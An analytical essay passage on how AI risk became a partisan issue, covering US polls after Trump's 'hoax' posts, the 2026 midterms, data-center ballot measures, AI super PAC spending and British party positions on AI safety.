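*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary that doesn't name its pollster, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. In that survey, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats prioritized safety over innovation in AI. Both figures were slightly lower than in Fox's May poll, taken before the posts, in which 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats put protecting the public first.

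Even that small drop among Republicans may not be real. In the September poll, 10% of them answered "not sure", while nearly all of Fox's respondents chose a side. Among Republicans who chose a side, 80% picked safety in September, slightly more than in May. If about a third of each sample was Republican, sampling error alone could move the figure by 7 or 8 points.

Strong worry didn't change much either. Quinnipiac had already found a 21-point gap between the parties in March, so the 24-point gap that YouGov found a few days after the posts doesn't show a response to Trump. In the Quinnipiac poll, 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, and in the YouGov poll, 29% thought its risks were "very serious". The questions differ, so this comparison could miss small changes, but Republicans clearly didn't stop worrying.

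Quinnipiac did repeat one question. In March, 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. This is a better comparison because the pollster and the question were the same, but a national total can stay flat while the parties move in opposite directions. If the parties were the same size, a 10-point fall among Republicans would cancel out a 10-point rise among Democrats.

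The AP-NORC poll began ten days after the president spent a day posting attacks on people who said AI needed to slow down, and 54% of Republicans still said it was developing too fast. About half of the party therefore disagreed with him, though a single poll can't show whether that share had fallen.

Differences in polling methods alone can shift results by more than the posts plausibly could. In the mid-September online poll, 19% of voters approved of Trump's handling of AI, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure. Less than two weeks later, AP-NORC found 31% approval and 67% disapproval. His approval probably didn't rise 12 points in that time. Nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents gave an opinion, and they came from a panel that represents all adults, including people unlikely to vote.

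Politico's poll doesn't cleanly measure opinion either before or after the posts. Politico published it on September 16, so at least some interviews probably took place before them. Politico also grouped respondents by their 2024 vote, which leaves out people who didn't vote and includes Trump voters who have since turned against him.

### Why a party cue might not show up yet

Many Republicans may not have noticed the cue. In the poll from September 15 and 16, only 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were not sure. Although 77% of Republicans approved of the job he was doing as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% had no opinion on it.

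Other news that month gave voters reasons to worry more about AI. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown. If those warnings made Republicans more worried and Trump's posts made them less worried, the polls could show no change even though both had an effect. Comparing Republicans with Democrats only partly solves this problem, because Trump's dismissal of the danger may have made Democrats more worried.

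A better approach is to interview the same people repeatedly, as the Annenberg center did earlier in 2026. Of the 1,320 adults in its summer survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the spring. Among those 1,241, opposition to new data centers in their area rose by about 12 points in four months. Among Republicans in the full samples, opposition rose from 39% to 54%. Opinion on AI can therefore change quickly, even in a party whose president wants more data centers.

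Republicans' views on regulation changed less over those months. The share who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%, which could easily be chance. If Republican voters were steadily adopting Trump's opposition to regulation, we would expect that share to fall. A new survey of the same people would show whether the share fell after September, but it couldn't separate the effect of the posts from that of other news.

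### Whether beliefs about AI already follow party

Beliefs about who will win and lose from AI divided voters along existing party lines in Borwein and colleagues' survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. The researchers used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. A significant share saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These people were more likely to support policies that delay job losses than policies that help workers adapt.

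Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit these divisions. That is plausible for jobs, because the parties already disagree about how much to protect workers from economic change. But the study can't show that the risk of extinction would divide voters the same way, or whether voters' party affiliation came before their beliefs about AI.

Arguments about extinction may have less to do with political values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. On extinction, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both thought human extinction was unacceptable, but disagreed about how quickly AI would become powerful and whether people could recover from a failure.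 Values played a larger part in disagreements about relationships between people and AI.

Although the factual dispute about global warming became partisan, a dispute about forecasts might not. Podcast guests have usually thought about AI for much longer than most voters have, so voters' reasons for disagreeing may differ from theirs.

None of these polls or studies measures how voters respond when they learn their leader's view. That would take an experiment. Researchers could show everyone the same warning about losing control of AI, then show a randomly chosen half Trump's claim that such warnings are a hoax. Any sizable difference between Republicans in the two halves would come from his message rather than other news that month. Showing another group Senator Hawley's support for safety tests would reveal whether a less prominent Republican can make the concern easier for Republicans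 to accept.

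## The 2026 midterm elections and the contest to own AI

In the autumn of 2026, many voters feared AI without thinking that either party would handle it better. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November after campaigning hard against data centers, and voters seem to have come to prefer them on that issue. It is much less clear that voters came to trust them on AI risk.

### Which party voters trust

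A New York Times/Siena poll released on September 15, the day after Trump's "hoax" posts, asked voters which party they trusted more on AI. 42% chose Republicans and 40% chose Democrats, a difference within the margin of error. But AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). They trailed by 7 points on both the economy and immigration, by 8 on the cost of living and by 10 on the deficit.

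Whether this made AI a Republican issue depends on how we measure ownership. The parties were tied on Egan's measure, but Green and Jennings's ranking made AI the Republicans' best issue in the poll. The tie also combined large differences by age, with Republicans leading by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailing by 32 among those under 30.

Other polls put Democrats ahead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a survey of 1,074 likely voters between September 16 and 20, gave them "a significant advantage". Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that in early October, 32% of Americans trusted Democrats more on AI, 23% trusted "Trump and Republicans" more, and 44% trusted neither or weren't sure.

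Trump's posts may explain part of the disagreement among the polls, since most or all of the Times/Siena interviews must have preceded them and the other two polls came afterward. Wording probably mattered too, because Navigator named Trump in its question, which would put off people who like Republicans but not the president.

The polls also differed in how many people took a side. Only about 18% of the Times/Siena sample chose neither party, compared with 44% of Navigator's. Navigator's result would match the Times/Siena one if 27% of its sample switched from a neutral answer to a party, and about 70% of those people picked Republicans. That is plausible. In *Trump and AI*, the online poll from mid-September, 42% of Republicans had no opinion on Trump's handling of AI, compared with 10% of Democrats. Many of those Republicans would presumably choose their own party if a pollster pressed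 them.

When a party owns an issue, its lead should survive changes of this kind. The lead on AI changed sides, and nearly half the public had no preference when a pollster made it easy to say so. Navigator Research found that only 20% had no preference on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. Neither party can count on gaining votes by drawing attention to AI, since a lead of a few points barely makes up for offending donors or a faction. But neither party has an old reputation on the issue to overcome.

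In the Navigator poll, 33% of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI and 52% disapproved. Disapproval split along party lines in the mid-September online poll, at 86% of Democrats, half of independents and 18% of Republicans. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters faulted both the administration and Congress.

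Democrats had gained only some of the trust that Trump lacked. The share of Americans who disapproved of his handling of AI was 20 points higher than the share who trusted Democrats on it. This fits Green and Jennings's finding that a rival rarely gains the trust that a governing party loses.

### Parties without a clear position

Democrats disagreed about AI policy. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders had a plan for public ownership of AI. Other Democrats wanted regulation, including transparency rules and "kill switches" for shutting a model down. A third group worried about losing investment. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said that parts of the country wanted economic development and that a national ban on data centers would be a mistake (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

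Attacking data centers let Democrats campaign on AI without settling these disagreements. A candidate could promise that technology companies would pay for their own electricity and not say who should own or test the models. Campaigns spent $311 million across 137 races on advertisements that mentioned AI data centers, according to figures from the advertising tracker AdImpact cited in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Democrats spent $234 million of that and Republicans $71 million, so voters heard about data centers mainly from Democrats.

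Republicans had to choose between the president and voters who were angry about data centers. Weeks before the election, Trump held a summit with technology executives, told AI companies to "self-regulate" and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". But in a CBS News exit poll described in *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their own community. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called his opponent, Republican senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Husted lost his seat to Brown by about 5 points.

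Data centers had become a wedge issue for Republicans, who could lose voters by defending them but contradicted Trump by attacking them. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached but still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new approvals.

Some Republican voters may have been moving toward the president's position on AI. Navigator Research found that the share of Republicans with a favorable view of AI rose from 47% to 54% between September and October, while the share with an unfavorable view fell from 48% to 39%. But Republicans had been just as favorable the previous December, so the September poll may have been an outlier. People can also come to like AI more and still think it just as dangerous.

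### The money on each side

Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, by the count in Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). Groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and groups that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million. (Another tracker puts the total at $79 million.)

Leading the Future, the main pro-AI-industry network, wants one national law that overrides state rules. Public First, its main rival, wants binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

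| Group | Main backers | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Lost three competitive races; won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff; Anthropic gave $40 million to a linked nonprofit | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
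| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

A candidate's party predicted the results better than the candidate's backers did, although the results look like a win for the safety side. Among the individual races Gage names, Democrats backed by either of the two big networks won all five of theirs, while Republicans backed by either won one of eight. In Florida's 25th District, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by the industry's network, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. The two smaller groups opposed ten people between them, nine of them Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

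The groups that wanted stricter rules also disagreed about whether AI should become a party issue. Public First thinks both parties have to own the issue, so it spent money to elect Republicans who favored safeguards. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want Democrats to become known as the party that stands up to the AI industry. If they succeed, a Republican who supports safeguards will sound more like a Democrat, which is what Public First was trying to prevent. Most of Public First's Republicans lost, so fewer Republicans in Congress will owe their seats to safety groups.

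### A primary in New York

The most expensive fight over AI took place inside the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, helped write the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, which is heavily Democratic, so the June primary mattered far more than the general election.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

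The AI industry was following a plan that had worked for cryptocurrency companies in 2024. Their super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars to punish candidates who favored strict regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. Defeating one opponent matters less than frightening the others. A state legislator who sees a colleague lose after writing an AI safety law may decide not to write one.

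The industry's money may have helped defeat Bores, an author of a safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Outside groups spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, so the race is poor evidence that industry money beats safety money. And because all the candidates were Democrats, it couldn't show which party voters trust on AI. It did show that Democrats in one district thought AI safety was worth competing over, and Egan's theory suggests that a party builds its reputation through such commitments.

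After the primary, the industry grew cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a contested race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The spending may have helped Andrews by giving her evidence for the nickname. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

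### Whether AI decided many votes

Commentators quickly disagreed about how much AI had affected the election. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers either crucial to their vote for Congress or a major influence on it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

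The 56% figure is less impressive next to the other answers in the same poll, which Lundry reports.

| Factor in the vote | Voters who called it crucial or major |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

On average, voters rated almost four of these five issues crucial or major. Only 23% said AI and data centers were crucial, and an Associated Press poll of voters found about the same share for AI data centers.

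However, few voters chose AI or data centers in polls that made them pick one issue. Data centers were the most important issue for 3% of voters in October polls by NBC and TrueDot.ai, and ranked 14th out of 15 in the TrueDot poll. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI drove 1% of votes. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll and would probably prefer a low number, but NBC had no such interest and found the same figure.

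TrueDot also tested how much the wording of the question matters. It asked a random half of its 1,952 respondents how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Many people apparently say an issue influenced them when the wording implies that it did. NBC asked how large a factor AI was, which probably had a similar effect.

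Even voters who sincerely call an issue a major factor may have voted the same way without it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed local data centers backed Democrats. But 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center, so if the parties were the same size and everyone voted for their own party, 58% of opponents would have backed Democrats. Most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican.

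Results in individual races are also hard to interpret. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, saw signs that data centers influenced a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and classed 13 of the first 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters". But Newsweek didn't report how common boosters were among the Republicans who kept their seats, so the count doesn't show whether boosters were more likely to lose.

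Reason concedes, however, that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, which made it harder for Democrats to stand out. Another possibility is that Democrats raised the subject most where they expected to struggle.

Democrats had many other advantages. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (PBS News, 2026) cites an Associated Press survey of voters in all 50 states, which found that most seemed exhausted by Trump. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue. Hashim's judgment therefore fits the evidence better than Reason's. AI could still have changed the result in a few close races, where a small number of votes can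 decide the winner.

### Where voters did decide on data centers

AI clearly mattered in local ballot measures, because they asked about little else. Lundry counted 47 measures in ten states, and the side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. (Other counts include 41 measures, with the industry winning one or two.)

Voters were most hostile to data centers when asked directly whether they wanted them in their area. In these advisory votes, an average of 81% chose restriction. Support averaged 51% for procedural rules that never mentioned data centers, such as a requirement for public votes on large developments. The industry's one win in Lundry's count was on a procedural rule in Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted.

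Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that restricted data centers. The towns that held these votes were often ones where residents had already organized against a project, so the country as a whole might vote differently. Still, the results show that people in Republican areas will vote against the AI industry when a candidate's party isn't part of the choice.

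### Concern about data centers is not AI-risk concern

When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% chose harm from AI, 15% chose strain on the power grid and 13% chose water use. A company that paid for its own power would satisfy someone worried about bills but not someone who fears losing control of AI.

The concerns do overlap. Persily thought broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, and participants in Cygnal's focus groups called them "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Restrictions could slow AI development as a side effect. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned US data center capacity. But companies could build elsewhere, and a moratorium doesn't require anyone to test a model.

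Data centers also divide the parties more than AI risk does, even though most people in both parties dislike having one nearby. The partisan gap on data centers was 25 points in CBS's exit poll, while the gap on whether AI would threaten humanity's future was 7 points in the Massachusetts poll. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

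Democrats may therefore have gained ownership of data centers as an issue without gaining it on AI risk. They led by 21 points on AI data centers among voters in battleground districts, according to a Hart Research poll that the advocacy group Climate Power cited in a memo after the election. Neither party had led in August, NJTODAY.NEWS reports. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and chose which findings to publish, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Some of the lead must reflect the Democrats' general popularity that autumn, but they were already ahead on most issues in September, so that popularity doesn't easily explain such a large gain.

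The distinction may not matter much to listeners. They heard Democrats attack data centers in advertisements for months and Trump blame Democrats for fears of extinction, so they may conclude that any complaint about AI comes from a Democrat. Campaigning about electricity bills could then make concern about AI risk a stronger partisan signal without changing anyone's view of the risk.

### Democrats' plans for 2028

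Democrats who might run for president in 2028 were already talking more about technology before the midterms. The research firm Upswing examined nearly 30,000 X posts and 3,868 press releases from the first nine and a half months of 2026, covering 21 possible candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the press releases, where only jobs and the economy came up more often (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*).

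Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of technology, commissioned the analysis. Its US director, Rishi Bharwani, said that AI had once been a "jump ball" for the two parties, but that Democrats were now "taking a meaningful advantage". The press releases focused most on data centers and banning phones in schools. These are popular subjects that affect daily life, but voters can't learn from either what a candidate would do about a model that its makers can't control.

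Democrats also have a chance to build a record in Congress. Hashim expects them to pass a law in early 2027 that requires companies to test their most powerful models and get approval for them. Trump would have to sign it, and Democrats would need some Republican votes in the Senate. Both parties could claim credit if many Republicans supported the law. With only a few Republican votes, Democrats would have a stronger claim to the issue, but Republicans could blame them for whatever went wrong.

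Other Democratic plans concern money and electricity. House Democrats drafted a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the AI boom collapses. At least 14 Democratic governors have acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, and nine newly elected ones have promised to do the same. Democrats have had more difficulty developing a policy on jobs. Mamo met young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun, and he suggested worker training and rules on layoffs caused by AI. But when asked how policymakers should respond to such fears, he said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet."

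## Britain: AI safety under Conservative and Labour governments

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was the British prime minister who made AI safety a government cause, and Andy Burnham, a Labour successor, has publicly praised him for it. A Democratic president would be very unlikely to do the same for a Republican. But Britain's parties have had very little to vote on regarding AI safety, so they may not yet have reached the point at which American politicians began to divide.

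### Sunak's summit and Labour's promise

After the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, Sunak said he wanted people to be reassured that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival*. That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests such models.

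Sunak's government placed few demands on AI companies and left regulation to existing agencies instead of creating a separate AI regulator. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, promised such a regulator in the summer of 2023, according to the University of York's *How could the General Election affect AI regulation?* (2024). Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, while the Conservative manifesto proposed no new AI law, as Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* notes. The parties already disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI, with Labour favouring stricter rules, as an American would expect, but neither denied that AI was dangerous.

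Labour won the election in July 2024 and then handled AI much as the Conservatives had. It did not introduce the expected bill on powerful AI models. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vance spoke. The British government said the text was vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute.

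Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, was one of those who objected when the Labour government dropped "safety" from the name, and he wanted the word back. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, called the new name "not helpful". In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (2026), he also complained that governments since 2016 had repeatedly decided against AI-specific laws. He had introduced his own AI bill in 2023, while his party was in power, so he wasn't just trying to attack Labour.

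### Burnham's warning

By September 2026 many members of Parliament wanted the government to do more. At an event in Parliament on September 7, speakers called for licenses for advanced AI and for legal powers for the institute (Figueiredo, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later, on the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It pointed out that companies deal with the institute voluntarily, and that regulators can't test a model before its release or stop the release. The committee wanted a single AI regulator and prior approval for some high-risk systems.

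The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's right to challenge decisions made with AI. Discrimination was one of the subjects that divided American state legislators, but the committee that produced this report had six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one member without a party. The report does not commit their parties to anything.

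The committee's Labour chair, Alex Sobel, also wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Later that month, Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" in writing global standards for advanced AI. Trump had told the same meeting a few hours earlier that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

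Burnham's government was divided. On October 1 his AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle ground between it and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). A week later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on which risks its rules should cover and how far they should go. The dispute was mostly inside the Labour Party, so it gave voters no clear party cue.

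Burnham gave his strongest warning on November 30, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He said that AI might soon improve itself with nobody directing it, and that people might not fully understand the changes or be sure of controlling them, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and named four "guardrails":

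- people can tell when an AI is going wrong, and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- developers build AI for good uses and keep it away from bad actors.

Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on these lines when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. But the only bill in the Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is on cybersecurity, not AI. Burnham was therefore asking other governments to agree to principles that British law did not yet require companies to follow.

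The transcript, which the Labour MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), also shows Burnham avoiding a party argument. He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, gave "credit to Rishi Sunak" for founding the institute, and mentioned that the King had been bringing people together to discuss AI. He borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, who signed the letter, had advised Sunak on AI and was now briefing a Labour prime minister. In Washington, by contrast, companies looked Democratic when they hired officials who had learned about AI under Biden.

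### Where the other parties stand

The other parties last published full programs for the 2024 election. The Conservatives wanted looser rules for innovation and thought this was compatible with leading the world on AI safety (The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*). The Liberal Democrats proposed one framework for AI across all industries, and citizens' assemblies to help decide how the country uses AI (Autonomy's *Manifesto Review*). The Greens wanted careful regulation, especially of the most advanced models (the Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*). They were also concerned about AI's effect on work.

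Reform UK, a right-wing party best known for opposing immigration, did not mention AI in its manifesto. It led the national polls until Labour overtook it in the autumn of 2026. It has no record on AI to defend, so it could copy Trump's position or attack the technology companies, as Senator Hawley does. Meguid's argument about new issues suggests the choice would matter. If Reform called the danger from AI a hoax, British voters would hear parties disagree about it, which they mostly have not so far.

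Such a dispute may be starting. On December 4, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) addressed the question in its title. British politicians had been discussing AI risk for more than three years by then, so if the question still needed asking, the dividing lines were probably not very obvious.

### What British voters think

Conservative and Labour voters were about equally pessimistic about AI regulation. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that only 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters were confident that British governments could regulate AI effectively. American answers to this kind of question tend to depend on who is president. The British figures are so low that they left little room for a partisan gap.

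Voters differ more about one remedy, a tax on work done by AI. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, 47% supported the tax and 20% opposed it.

| Vote at the last election | Support a tax on AI |
|---|---|
| Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green | 55–58% |
| Conservative | 38% |
| Reform UK | 34% |

More Conservatives supported the tax than opposed it, and Reform voters were almost evenly split. But the gap between Labour and Conservative voters was at least 17 points, wider than the American gap on strict regulation in the Massachusetts poll. Left and right have long disagreed about taxes, so the result probably reflects views on taxes more than views on AI. It can't show whether Conservatives fear losing control of AI less than Labour voters do.

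*UK Compass*, a survey report on AI and British politics, found that voters who had left Labour were more worried about AI than others. Those who no longer trusted the state to act tended to choose Reform, while those who still did tended to choose the Greens. If this is right, a British listener who hears someone worry about AI can't easily tell whether the speaker is on the left or the right. Worry about AI may not have caused anyone to leave Labour, since unhappy people may worry more about everything.

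Age may be a better guide than party to how Britons view AI. More in Common finds that older Britons are more suspicious of AI and use it less, while the youngest adults are twice as likely as everyone else to use it to learn, write or get emotional support. Labour voters are the heaviest users of AI assistants, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*, so it is hard to treat Labour as the party of people who dislike the technology.

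British pollsters do not seem to have asked which party people trust most on AI. The polling company Survation asked about 16 issues in October 2026, but AI was not one of them. Herbert (2026), in *Labour now the most trusted party on nearly every major issue*, reports that Labour led on every issue except immigration, up from only seven issues in July. Such a quick gain mostly reflects a rise in Labour's general popularity, so a Labour lead on AI would have been weak evidence that the party owned the issue.

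### Why Britain might differ from the United States

Britain and the United States may have looked more alike in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out moderates, which usually makes a gap look wider than one between parties. The gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives hardly changed, much as the climate gap at first grew mainly because of changes among Democrats. Britain could follow the same path a few years later.

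The most obvious explanation for the difference among politicians is that a Conservative acted first. British Conservatives can't easily call AI safety a left-wing invention when their own prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the summit. But a party can abandon a cause its leader took up early. In the late 1980s, the Conservative prime minister Margaret Thatcher was among the first world leaders to warn about climate change. In November 2026, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, ordered the party's candidates to sign a pledge to scrap Britain's net zero target. If the Conservatives also turned against AI safety, Sunak's early start would seem to have delayed a partisan split at most.

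The institute may help because it speaks for the state and has now served prime ministers of both main parties. Its letter was also cautious, with its writers "highly uncertain" about whether AI would outrun human control. The United States had an institute too, yet Republicans came to distrust the word "safety". A Democratic administration had founded it, so the effect of having an institute is hard to separate from the effect of which party acted first. Researchers could separate them by showing British voters the same warning attributed to the institute, a Labour minister or a Conservative. If Conservative and Reform voters found the institute no more convincing than the Labour minister, the messenger would not explain much.

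Campaign money is much scarcer in Britain. The law limited each party to about £34 million in the 2024 election, less than American super PACs focused on AI spent in 2026. It also bans paid political advertising on television and radio. An AI company therefore can't spend against a British legislator on the scale that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores. But Trump attacked Biden's AI order before most of the AI money arrived, and the British left and right disagree about climate change despite the spending limits. If British parties also split on AI under these limits, that would be further evidence against campaign money as the explanation for the partisan divide.

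Britain also has five parties that win many votes across England, which makes it harder to guess exactly which one a speaker supports. If the five were the same size and their supporters backed an AI tax at the rates YouGov found, someone who wanted the tax would have less than a 25% chance of supporting Labour. They would have about a 70% chance of supporting Labour, the Liberal Democrats or the Greens, compared with 60% for a randomly chosen voter. Having more parties can therefore make someone's party harder to guess without preventing a divide between left and right. It may even encourage one, because a smaller party can gain by taking a position that most voters dislike. A country with many parties and a wide left-right gap on AI risk would be evidence against the idea that having more parties prevents the divide.

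Low salience doesn't explain much of the difference between the two countries, because few people vote on AI in either. In 2024, only 9% of British adults named AI when asked, without prompting, for the three most likely causes of human extinction, according to Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks*. In *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy* (July 2026), Coleman doubted that Burnham's constituents were worried about access to Anthropic's latest model. Low salience could still help to explain why no British party has made AI a partisan issue. Worry about AI was rising in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, so this explanation can be tested. If AI becomes a major voting issue and the parties still agree about the danger, low salience wasn't the reason for their agreement.

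I think two other differences matter more. No leader of a large British party seems to have called AI risk a hoax, so supporters have had no such cue to follow. British governments have also discussed the danger for years without making companies do much about it, while American climate politics became partisan when politicians proposed taxes and binding limits. A British bill with compulsory tests would help show which difference matters more. If Conservatives and Reform opposed the bill's cost but still took the danger seriously, that would suggest that America's dispute over the danger itself depends heavily on Trump. If they began to deny the danger once they disliked the bill, the proposed regulation would be the more likely cause of such disputes.
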